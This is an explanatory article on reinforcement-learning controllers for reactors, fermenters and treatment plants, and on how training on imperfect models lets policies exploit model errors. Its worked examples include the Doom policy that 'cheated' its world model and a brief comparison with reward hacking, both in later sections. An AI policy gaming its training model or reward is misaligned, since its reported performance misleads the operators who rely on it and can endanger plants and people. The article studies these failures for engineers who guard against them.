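# Reinforcement-learning controllers that exploit errors in models of industrial plants

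## Why are plant controllers trained on models, and what can go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Over the last decade, chemical engineers have tried it on reactors, distillation columns, fermenters and wastewater treatment, where it competes with two established methods. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adjusts a valve or heater according to the gap between a measurement and its target. Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead with a mathematical model of the process. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PID and MPC as the most popular methods in the industry.

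A learning controller needs far more practice than it can get on a working plant, so engineers train it on a model. No model matches its plant exactly. Training favours whatever actions score well in the model, including some that do so only because the model predicts their effects incorrectly. A controller that has learned such actions can look excellent in simulation and then overheat a reactor or spoil a batch on the real plant.

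### A cooled reactor

The standard teaching example is a stirred tank with a cooling coil. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a free library of simulated control problems, use a version in which a chemical A flows into the tank and reacts to form B, while water in the coil carries off the heat. With $r$ for the rate of the reaction, two equations describe it:

$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{q\,(C_{\mathrm{in}} - C_A)}{V} - r$$

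$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{q\,(T_{\mathrm{in}} - T)}{V} + \frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,r}{\rho C_p} + \frac{UA\,(T_c - T)}{V \rho C_p}$$

$C_A$ is the concentration of A in the tank and $T$ is the temperature. The terms with $q$ account for fresh feed coming in and liquid leaving. The reaction rate is $r = C_A\,k\,e^{-E_A/RT}$, which rises steeply with temperature. The last term is the heat that crosses the coil wall to water at temperature $T_c$. Cooling matters a lot because a hotter tank reacts faster and releases more heat.

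The tank is the *plant*, though many studies also use that word for a detailed simulation that stands in for the real process. Its *state* is the pair $C_A$ and $T$. The *action* is the cooling-water temperature, which the controller sets to between 295 and 302 K, 60 times in a 25-minute run. After each step the controller receives a *reward*, here a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the measured state and its target. The *return* is the total reward over the run, sometimes with later rewards given less weight. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network.

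A *constraint* is a limit that the plant must stay within, whatever the return. In one experiment, Bloor and colleagues required the reactor temperature to stay between 321 and 327 K. Because feeds fluctuate and sensors are noisy, engineers often state a constraint as a probability. They might require the temperature to stay within its limits for the whole run in 99 runs out of 100.

### Two ways to find an action

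Reinforcement learning improves the policy by comparing runs. In the method that Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization*, applied to simulated bioreactors, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each action, and the program draws the action at random from that distribution. It does this for $K$ complete runs, computes the return $J_k$ of each, and subtracts the average return $b$. It then shifts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the actions from better-than-average runs become more likely:

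$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k - b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(u_t^k \mid x_t^k)$$

where $\pi_\theta(u \mid x)$ is the probability of action $u$ in state $x$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The plant's equations appear nowhere in this formula. They enter only through the runs, so a return that comes from a fault in the model counts for exactly as much as one that the plant would also have produced. Other algorithms learn an estimate of the return to expect from each state and action, but they learn it from runs as well.

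MPC has no training phase of this kind. At every step, a solver takes the current state and searches for the sequence of future actions with the best predicted performance, and the controller applies only the first of them. For the cooled reactor, Bloor and colleagues used a prediction horizon of 17 steps, about seven minutes. The temperature limits are explicit constraints on the predicted states, whereas reinforcement learning more often includes such limits as penalties in the reward. When the model is nonlinear, as it is here, the method is called nonlinear MPC (NMPC). MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, while a trained policy needs only one pass through a network. Both methods depend on a model, but reinforcement learning uses it during training and MPC uses it throughout operation.

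### Why the plant cannot be the training ground

Training a controller on a real plant would usually take too long. Bloor and colleagues trained each algorithm for 50,000 steps. Their simulated reactor takes a step every 25 seconds, so the same training on a real tank would take two weeks of continuous operation. Their simulated extraction column takes one step an hour, so training on a real one would take nearly six years. Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained on 100 rounds of 800 simulated batches, which would take 219 years in a real fermenter at one batch a day. They used only 25 batches on the "plant", which was itself a more complex simulation. These times are for a single training run, and engineers normally repeat training many times to find good settings.

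The early trials are also the worst. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) attributes the "prohibitive amounts of data" to the policy starting from random parameters. On the cooled reactor, such a policy sets arbitrary water temperatures, some too warm to control the reaction. Off-specification product costs money, and breaking a limit can damage equipment or injure people. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) calls offline learning "absolutely required" for these reasons.

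Pan and colleagues describe the usual way around the problem. The policy starts out random or as a copy of an existing controller, does most of its learning in simulation, and then moves to the plant, where it may continue to adapt. A few groups have continued training on real equipment after initial training away from the plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) cites a controller for acidity in open algae ponds that first learned from the records of a PID controller and was then adjusted daily on the real system.

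### Three kinds of training model

A *first-principles simulator* consists of physical and chemical laws, like the two reactor equations. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, note that such models take deep understanding and a lot of labour to build, but that their laws may still hold outside the conditions used to fit their parameters. These simulators can also be slow. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), detailed models of chemical processes are often too complex to generate the large amounts of data that training needs.

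A *surrogate* is a fast model that engineers fit to plant records or to the output of a slower simulator. It is quick to build and requires little physical knowledge, but it needs more data, and its predictions may fail a short way outside the range of that data. Records from a working plant may cover only a narrow range, because operators keep conditions steady.

A *hybrid model* combines the two. In a serial hybrid of the cooled reactor, a neural network would supply the reaction rate to the unchanged mass and energy balances. In a parallel hybrid, a network would correct the complete simulator's predictions, having learned from past differences between prediction and measurement. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a serial hybrid cannot be expected to beat the plain physical model if the balances have the wrong form, and that a parallel correction may not help when conditions differ drastically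 from those in the data. Researchers have trained policies on all three kinds of model. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) lists among its examples a hybrid of physical equations and neural networks, and a surrogate whose training included knowledge of the process dynamics.

### Mismatch, exploitation and reward error

*Plant-model mismatch* is any difference between how the model and the plant respond to the same actions. Some is always present, and often it does only modest harm. Suppose dirt on the cooling coil makes heat transfer a few per cent worse than in the training model. The policy will cool slightly too little and the concentration will sit a little off target, but a policy trained on the correct value would have followed much the same strategy. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats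 a reactor of this type and expects this kind of loss, because differences between the process and the equations make the offline policy suboptimal. It proposes fine-tuning the policy on process data. The drop in performance caused by mismatch is called the "sim-to-real gap", a term borrowed from robotics, and *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that controllers designed this way can be sensitive to it.

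In *model exploitation*, by contrast, the policy chooses an action because of the model's error. Suppose the reward rises with the amount of A converted, and the surrogate was fitted to records with almost no data above 325 K. By accident of the fit, it predicts that the temperature levels off at 326 K however warm the cooling water is. Over thousands of simulated runs, those with the warmest water have the highest returns and never exceed the 327 K limit, so training makes the policy steadily more likely to choose warm water. On the real plant, the temperature keeps rising and exceeds the limit. Retraining on a corrected surrogate would stop the policy from choosing the warm water, whereas in the dirty-coil example it would change little. Mowbray and colleagues were referring to this danger when they wrote that methods should take into account "that RL exploits the mathematical nature of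 the offline model".

A policy can break the same limit without any model error if its reward leaves out something the engineers want. Bloor and colleagues trained two policies on the cooled reactor and tested both in the simulation used for training, so there was no model error to exploit. One reward covered only the distance from the target; the other also subtracted a penalty for leaving the 321–327 K band. The policy trained without the penalty overshot the band while tracking its concentration targets. Its violation rate was 0.0727, against 0.0003 for the policy trained with the penalty. (The paper defines the rate as a share of runs, but it shows only 50 runs of 60 steps, and 0.0003 is what one violation in 3,000 steps would give, so the rate may be a share of steps.)

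Writers often group these failures together. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) warns in one sentence that agents "might exploit unforeseen aspects of the simulation or reward function". But the remedies have little in common. A temperature penalty fixes the reward in the PC-Gym experiment, but it would not help with the imaginary surrogate, because training computes the penalty from the predicted temperature, which never exceeds 326 K. A better model would correct the surrogate's errors but would not fix a bad reward.

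The causes are hard to separate on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory, which had two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. The policy was trained on a physical simulator calibrated with measurements from the site. Over two days of validation, the simulator's energy totals were accurate to within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

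| | Simulation, 90 days: rule-based | Simulation, 90 days: learned policy | Real network, 3 days: rule-based | Real network, 3 days: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Return (higher is better) | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

The policy outperformed the existing rules on all three measures in simulation but did worse than them on all three in the real network. Mismatch between the model and the network clearly contributed: several calibrated parameters had ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues read as a sign of unresolved model or measurement error. The design of the learning problem probably contributed too. In both settings, the policy kept switching the storage between charging and discharging, left one heat and power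 unit off and did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to missing forecasts, the weights in the reward and too heavy a discount on later rewards. It is not known whether the policy also exploited the simulator. To find out, researchers would have to identify the simulator error that favoured these actions, correct it and retrain the policy. The comparison is also limited because it covered only three days of operation and the starting states were unequal.

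### Tests on the training model

Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025), in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, found that most applications still exist only in simulation. Tests in simulation can be useful if the test simulation differs from the training model. But Mowbray and colleagues observed that results in earlier work on process control were "often validated on the same model" used to train the policy, which amounts to assuming that the model describes the process perfectly.

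Such a test cannot reveal exploitation, which shows up as a return that is high in the training model and lower on the plant. When the training model also stands in for the plant, the two returns are the same quantity, so they will agree apart from random variation however badly the policy has exploited the model. The test can even rank controllers in the wrong order. In the surrogate that levels off at 326 K, the policy with the warm water would outscore a cautious one, and the study would report it as the better controller.

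Testing a controller under harder conditions in the same simulation does not reveal errors in the model. Bloor and colleagues trained two algorithms on the reactor with feed temperatures between 330 and 370 K, then tested them at 375 K. The algorithm that had come closer to an ideal controller within the training range did worse than the other at 375 K. This result is useful for judging how well the policies tolerate unfamiliar disturbances. But the simulated reactor followed the same equations throughout, so none of the trials could have revealed an error in them.

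Testing a policy in a second simulation with different equations is better than testing it in the training model. Petsagkourakis and colleagues did this in their first case study. In their training model, the feed adds to the reactant at a rate that depends only on the inflow. In the simulated plant, the rate also depends on the mixture in the tank, and random disturbances act on both concentrations. A policy that relied on the simpler equation would get a lower return in the simulated plant. This test can reveal only errors that the two simulations do not share. If both used the same wrong reaction rate, the policy would pass, and the mistake would be discovered on the real plant.

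## Why does training seek out a model's errors?

Training compares policies by their return in the model. The policy learns to avoid actions that the model underrates, so the plant never carries them out, and to take actions that the model overrates. The errors that affect the plant are therefore mostly overestimates, even when the model errs equally often in both directions. An invented reactor with a single setting shows how much this can reduce performance.

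### A reactor with one setting

The controller chooses a constant temperature $T$, up to 100 °C, and the training model predicts an hourly profit of $2(T-80)$. Operators have always run the reactor below 90 °C, most recently at 88 °C, and the model is exact in that range. Above 90 °C, a side reaction destroys product and reduces the hourly profit by $0.5(T-90)^2$. The model omits this reaction because it doesn't appear in any past records.

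| Temperature (°C) | Profit in the model | Profit on the plant | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 92 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 95 | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 40 | −10 | 50 |

In the model, each extra degree adds 2 to profit. Training therefore raises the temperature to the limit, where the model predicts a profit of 40. The real plant loses 10 at that temperature, whereas it earned 16 at the old setting. The plant's highest possible profit is 22, at 92 °C, where the value of one more degree equals the extra damage from the side reaction.

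Checking the model against past records would not have revealed the problem, because its error on all of them is zero. Going beyond the familiar range could have helped. Moving from 88 to 92 °C would have raised the plant's profit by 6, and profit stays above its 88 °C level up to about 95.5 °C. But the model's predictions give the controller no reason to stop raising the temperature.

The location of an error also matters more than its size. A model could include the side reaction but overstate the profit by 50 at every temperature. Its error would be as large everywhere as the training model's is at its worst point, but training on it would still find 92 °C.

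A day of operation at 100 °C would expose the error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed records, notes that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such mistakes because the policy tries the actions it overrates and observes the results. A policy trained only on a model never gets this correction.

### Choosing the highest score

Part of the overestimate comes from choosing the policy with the highest predicted return, and this part arises even when the model is right on average. Suppose that 100 policies would perform equally well on the plant, and that the model's errors in predicting their returns are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The policy with the highest predicted return is the one with the largest positive error, so it is overrated by about 2.5 on average. With ten policies the overestimate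 averages about 1.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9. Training can compare tens of thousands of simulated runs, but the effective number of independent candidates is much smaller because policies that differ only slightly share most of their errors.

In this example the overestimate does no harm, since all the policies are equally good. If their true returns also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's predicted return is about 3.5 above the average, and half of that is error. Its true return is about 1.8 above the average, whereas the best policy's is 2.5 above. The winner is still a good policy, so selection alone does not explain a reactor that loses money.

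Selection is dangerous because some policies have much larger errors than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 equally good policies keep to familiar conditions, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other ten go outside those conditions, where the standard deviation is 1. The selected policy will be one of those ten more than 99 times in 100.

Algorithms that learn to estimate the return from each state and action repeat this selection many times. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) calls the result "iterative error exploitation". The policy chooses actions with overestimated returns, and the next round of estimation passes the overestimate back to the states that lead to those actions. When the data set is fixed, the same errors can do more damage in each round. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* reproduces an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which this kind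 of algorithm learned to control a simulated running robot from fixed data. The true return rose at first and then fell sharply with further training, and larger data sets did not generally prevent the fall.

### Moving away from the data

A policy that only repeats what the operators did will perform about as well as they did. To do better, it has to act differently, which often leads to conditions that are rare in the records, where a fitted model is least reliable.

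Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, studied this with neural-network models of simulated robots. Their basic method alternated between collecting data and improving the policy on the model. It was highly unstable on the harder tasks because the policy kept moving into regions with too little data. They stress that the usual guards against overfitting are not enough. Cross-validation estimates the model's error on data similar to its training data, which a new policy does not produce. Stopping training early, based on returns from separate starting states, helped only partly, because the same model calculated those returns and tended to make the same mistakes.

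In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) fitted a model to data from one policy, kept improving the policy without refitting the model, and recorded the model's error on each new version of the policy. The error grew as the policies diverged from the original. It grew more slowly when the model had more data, so a larger data set improved the model's predictions outside the range of the data as well as inside it.

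In the best-known case, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive. The network learned from recordings of random play, and a policy then trained entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that prevented attacks in the imitation but would not in the real game. In some rollouts the monsters never fired, and when a fireball did start to form, the policy's movements made it vanish.

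The policy in this case had only 1,088 parameters. According to the retelling in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it learned through an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. CMA-ES needs only the final score of each run. Exploiting a model therefore requires neither a large network nor any knowledge of the model's equations. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that this policy had access to the model's internal memory as well as the simulated picture, which made weaknesses easier to find.

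Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give an even simpler example, in which a simulated route through a maze takes three steps instead of seven because it passes through a wall. They argue, citing earlier work, that exploitation in practice occurs mostly where epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce, is high. This account best fits models fitted to data. A first-principles simulator may need little data, but engineers have checked it only over some range of conditions, and a missing side reaction can go unnoticed outside that range.

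### Errors that build up over a run

The one-setting reactor needs only a single prediction. A rollout needs many, and each starts from the state that the previous one produced. Suppose that a model's temperature prediction is off by a small amount $e$ at every step, always in the same direction, and that the process multiplies any existing deviation by a factor $a$ from one step to the next. After $n$ steps the total deviation is

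$$e\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}).$$

Over 60 steps, this comes to about $10e$ if $a = 0.9$, $60e$ if $a = 1$, and more than $3{,}000e$ if $a = 1.1$. A well-cooled continuous reactor resembles the first case, because cooling and outflow damp any disturbance. A tank in which any difference between inflow and outflow accumulates resembles the second. A reactor close to thermal runaway, where heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat, resembles the third.

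Errors in a real model vary in sign, and many would cancel out along a randomly chosen path, but training favours sequences of actions along which the errors combine to raise the predicted return. Sudden events can also make errors build up faster. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a robot's predicted and real paths can quickly diverge after it touches something, even if the model's error at each step is small.

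The *simulation lemma* bounds the damage from model errors. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the standard form and a tighter one. The setting is a process that moves between discrete states, with rewards between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The largest possible return is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter.

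Two numbers describe the model's error. The first, $\epsilon_R$, is the largest error in the expected reward at any state. The second, $\epsilon_T$, is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, found by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. It ranges from 0 to 2, because probability missing from one state must turn up in another. A value of 0.02 means that 1% of the probability is in the wrong place. If $V$ is a policy's expected return on the plant and $\hat V$ its expected return in the model, then for every policy and every starting state

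$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the horizon, and the second grows with its square because each mistake in predicting the next state can change all the rewards in the steps that remain. In a run of $H$ steps without discounting, the model can assign a share $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong states at each step. Adding up the effects on later rewards gives $\epsilon_T H(H-1)/4$, so doubling the run from 60 to 120 steps roughly quadruples the possible error.

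For long horizons the standard bound is too pessimistic, because its derivation allows the same probability to go astray more than once. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the share that has not yet gone astray. At least a fraction $q = 1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of that share survives each step, and their bound works out as

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma q} + \frac{\gamma\,(1-q)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma q)}.$$

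The table compares the two for a model with exact rewards and 1% of the probability in the wrong place.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon and largest possible return | Standard bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At the longest horizon, the standard bound is ten times the largest possible return, so it gives no information. The sharper bound stays below that maximum, but it still allows a 1% error per step to account for nine-tenths of the return. Lobel and Parr construct a process that reaches the sharper bound, which proves that no better bound is possible. An industrial example could be a fermenter that earns 1 per step until contamination permanently ends production. If the model leaves out a 1% chance of contamination at each step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, it predicts a return of 100, but the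 plant averages about 50.

The lemma compares one policy's returns in the model and on the plant, whereas training chooses between policies. In the one-setting reactor, the policy that training chose has a return on the plant 32 lower than that of the best policy. The model overestimated the chosen policy's return by 50 and the best policy's by 2, and it predicted a lead of 16 for the chosen policy, so the loss is $50 - 2 - 16 = 32$. The predicted lead cannot increase the loss, because training picks the policy with the highest predicted return. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the sizes of the two errors, which is at most twice the lemma's bound.

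These formulas show why long horizons are risky, but they are hard to use for a real plant. If a deterministic simulator predicts 325.00 K and the plant reaches 325.01 K, the predicted and actual states differ, so $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, the same as if the prediction were off by 50 K. Lobel and Parr mention related bounds for processes that respond smoothly, which use the distance between states instead.

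The lemma also requires the largest error at any state and action, but engineers can measure the error only where they have data. Janner and colleagues derived a bound that separates the error on the data from the change in policy. With a perfect fit to the data, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula allows an overestimate of 400 if the new policy moves 1% of its action probability, although the largest possible return is 100. They call this kind of analysis overly pessimistic, partly because it assumes nothing about how well a model extends to nearby conditions.

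### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers wrote about the problem before they called it "model exploitation". Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, noted that the simplest way to use a learned model is to assume it is correct, and looked for a way to avoid catastrophic failures during learning. "Exploiting" in that title means making use of uncertainty estimates, not taking advantage of errors. Other early work used the term "model bias". In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues wrote of policies exploiting regions with little data, and Ha and Schmidhuber headed their account of the *Doom* policy "Cheating the World Model". In 2019, Janner and colleagues put "model exploitation" in quotation marks and described it as a problem that several recent papers had raised. In 2020, Ibarz and colleagues called it well known.

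A formal definition came later. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation as a disagreement about which of two policies is better. Write $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the training model and $J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$ for its expected return on the plant. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

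$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

In the one-setting reactor, 100 °C scores 40 in the model but −10 on the plant, while 88 °C scores 16 on both. The model therefore ranks these two temperatures in the wrong order, and it does the same for any two temperatures between 92 and 100 °C.

This definition is narrower in one way than the informal one, because it covers only models that reverse a ranking of policies. It excludes a model that overstates every return by 50, and one that gives every policy the same return, however useless that model may be. Ha and Schmidhuber came close to building the second kind when they turned their model's randomness down almost to zero. The monsters in the model then never fired, whatever the policy did, and policies earned near-perfect scores there but did worse than random play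 in the real game.

In another way the definition is broader, because it requires only that a reversed pair exists, whether or not training would ever find it. Exploitation in this sense is very hard to avoid. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model and a plant are exploitable whenever neither gives all policies the same return, the two do not rank all policies identically, and the set of policies contains an *open set*. This last condition means that the set includes some policy and every policy reached by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

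The proof uses such small adjustments. At any policy, one direction of change raises the model's return fastest, and one raises the plant's return fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that step form a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the directions to coincide throughout the open set. But the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for functions of this kind, agreement in a small region extends to the whole space of policies. The model and the plant would then rank every policy identically, which the conditions exclude.

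Limiting the search to good policies does not help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best. However, the proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions, while temperatures and flows are continuous. It also leaves open whether the result holds for a controller with few adjustable parameters. A PID controller has three, and in a process with many states, the set of policies they can produce has too few dimensions to contain an open set of the policy space.

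A short list of approved policies is not necessarily safe either, since a model can rank even two policies in the wrong order. Suppose a fermenter can use feed A or feed B. On the plant, A carries a 10% risk of contamination at each step, but the model assigns that risk to B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model predicts a return of 10 for A and 5.3 for B, while the actual returns are 5.3 for A and 10 for B. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use a pair of this form in one of their proofs. They leave open which conditions on a finite list of policies would guarantee that a model that differs from the plant but is still informative produces no such reversals.

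The theory of model errors differs here from that of *reward hacking*, in which the reward used for training ranks two policies in the opposite order to the reward the designers intended. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that any finite set of policies allows some safe simplification of the reward, apart from a degenerate case that Bhamidipaty and colleagues identified. A simplified reward might score two policies as equal, but it never puts a pair in the wrong order. No such guarantee holds for models. In one task with three policies, every possible model ranks the policies in the same order, so no simplification exists. This counterexample shows only that the guarantee fails, although the task itself is harmless because no model can rank its policies wrongly.

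The two problems are still related, because every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. Given any reversed pair of policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a new reward that ranks the two in the plant's order inside the unchanged training model. The construction is of little use as a repair, because it requires knowing the reversed pair in advance. Not every case of reward hacking corresponds to a case of exploitation, however. If a reward depends only on the actions, such as a charge for steam, a policy's return may be the same in every model. No error in the model could then reverse the ranking, even if the designers chose the wrong reward.

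None of these theorems gives the size of a plant's loss. A reversal between 92 and 93 °C in the one-setting reactor costs half a unit of profit, while the one between 88 and 100 °C costs 26. If every policy under consideration is within 0.01 of the plant's best, a reversal among them loses at most 0.01. The size of the model's error is also a poor guide to the loss. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared several pairs of small models in which the largest possible return was 10. In one exploitable pair, up to 81% of the next-state probability was misplaced, and the largest reversal was 0.66. In another, up to 64% was misplaced, and the largest reversal was 4.35. They also derive a planning horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

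A reversal also does not mean that training will end up at the wrong policy. Janner and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated hopping robot on short rollouts and found that its returns in the model and in the original simulation were highly correlated, with no sign of exploitation. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that imperfect models are safe, but experiments are still needed to determine whether a given policy has exploited a given model.

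### Why the damage gathers at limits

If profit keeps rising with temperature or throughput until something goes wrong, the best policy in the model runs the plant at a limit. Model errors do more harm there than elsewhere because of the shape of the profit curve.

Near a smooth peak in profit, a small error in the setting reduces profit very little. Above 90 °C, the profit of the one-setting reactor is $22 - 0.5(T-92)^2$, so missing the best temperature by 1 °C reduces profit by 0.5, and missing it by 0.1 °C reduces it by only 0.005. At a limit, even a small error can cause a violation. If a reactor must stay below 327 K and a policy holds the predicted temperature at exactly 327 K, the plant exceeds the limit whenever the model's prediction is even slightly too low. When the prediction is slightly too high, the plant runs a little cool and loses a little profit.

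When errors in the two directions are equally likely, such a policy breaks the limit about half the time. Making the model's errors ten times smaller makes each violation ten times smaller, but violations remain just as frequent. To keep the reactor within its limit in 99 runs out of 100, engineers must leave a margin, or *back-off*, between the planned temperature and the limit. For a single normally distributed error, the margin has to be about 2.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 °C and each degree is worth 2 units of profit an hour, the margin costs nearly 5 units an hour.

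Training penalises only predicted violations, so it does not encourage the policy to keep this margin. Random disturbances in the training model do push the policy back from the limit, but only by a distance suited to those disturbances, regardless of errors in the model itself. A temperature sensor also helps, since the policy can respond to a reading that is too high. But the plant may already have crossed the limit by then, and violations of some quality limits, such as the limit on impurity at the end of a batch, may not be detectable until it is too late to act.

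Training favors the options that look best in the model, which makes an unsafe error more likely than not. Suppose there are ten equally profitable ways to run up to the temperature limit, each with an independent error that is equally likely to go either way. The most attractive one in the model is the one whose temperature the model underestimates most, because it appears to leave the most room for extra production. Its error is unsafe unless the model overestimates the temperature for all ten, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. Operators have usually kept well away from the limit, so the records contain little that could correct the model there.

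## How do models learned from plant data mislead a policy?

A model fitted to plant records can learn only from actions that someone took on the plant. Those actions usually cover a narrow range, and most are reactions to disturbances. The model can fit these records very well and still be wrong about the effects of actions a policy will try.

### How little the records cover

Suppose a treatment plant adds iron salt to wastewater to remove phosphate, and each extra unit of dose lowers the phosphate concentration by 0.5 mg/L. Influences unrelated to the dose scatter the readings with a standard deviation of 0.2 mg/L. If the dose varies with a standard deviation of 1 unit, 16 independent readings are enough to estimate its effect with a standard error of 0.05. If operators hold the dose steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the same precision requires 1,600 readings. Even then,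 the estimate applies only to the narrow range of doses in use.

Coverage gets much worse as the number of actions grows. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies to advise the operators of coal-fired power stations. They had one to two million records, collected over one to two years, and 30 to 50 actions after merging related controls. If each of 30 actions could only be high or low, there would be more than a billion combinations, and two million records could include at most about one in 500 of them. The real share is smaller because operators repeat familiar combinations, and Zhan and colleagues call the recorded strategies "stereotyped".

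### When the data describe the controller

More records of the same kind do not help if a feedback controller chose the actions. Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control*, worked with data from a treatment plant in Agtrup, Denmark, whose controller sets the dose of iron salts according to the gap between measured phosphate and its target. Suppose that the target is 1 mg/L and that a controller of this type adds 2 units of dose for every mg/L above it. Each unit again lowers phosphate by 0.5 mg/L. As the incoming load changes, the plant settles at these values:

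| Phosphate without dosing (mg/L) | Dose | Measured phosphate (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Phosphate and dose rise together because a heavy load raises both. Fitting a model to the last two columns gives phosphate as $1 + 0.5 \times \text{dose}$, which is the controller's rule rearranged. The equation matches every record exactly, but its dose coefficient has the wrong sign. A policy trained on this model to minimise phosphate would stop dosing, because the model predicts 1 mg/L at a dose of zero. The plant would actually discharge between 2 and 4 mg/L.

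Measuring the load would not solve the problem here. The dose is always the load minus 1, so three equations fit the table perfectly: the correct one, one with the wrong sign, and one in which phosphate depends on the load alone and the dose has no effect. A single experiment would show which is correct. If an operator gave a dose of 3 units at a load of 3, the equations would predict phosphate levels of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.0 mg/L respectively, and the plant would settle at 1.5.

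Engineers call records made under feedback *closed-loop data*. They call data *poorly excited* when the actions vary too little, or too closely with other variables, for their effects to be estimated. Real records are less extreme than those in the table, because the dose varies somewhat independently of the load when pumps reach their limits, targets change or operators override the controller. How much information this adds depends on the plant and can't be judged from the number of records.

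### Good predictions one step ahead

Most fitted models learn to predict the next reading from recent ones. In a slow process, a model can do this well without learning what the actions do. Suppose phosphate readings arrive every minute and an extra unit of dose lowers the next reading by only 0.005 mg/L, but lowers phosphate by 0.5 mg/L if the higher dose continues for several hours. If other influences cause a typical one-minute prediction error of 0.05 mg/L and the dose has a standard deviation of 1 unit, leaving the dose out of the model increases that error by only about half a per cent. Over a day, however, the model's predictions would miss the dose's entire effect, which the policy needs to learn.

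The Agtrup work shows how much accuracy can differ between short and long predictions. Mohammadi and colleagues used 19 months of records to train six models, each of which predicted the next reading from the last 240. The six were a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence), three transformer-based networks and two linear models. Their accuracy on test data exceeded 97%.

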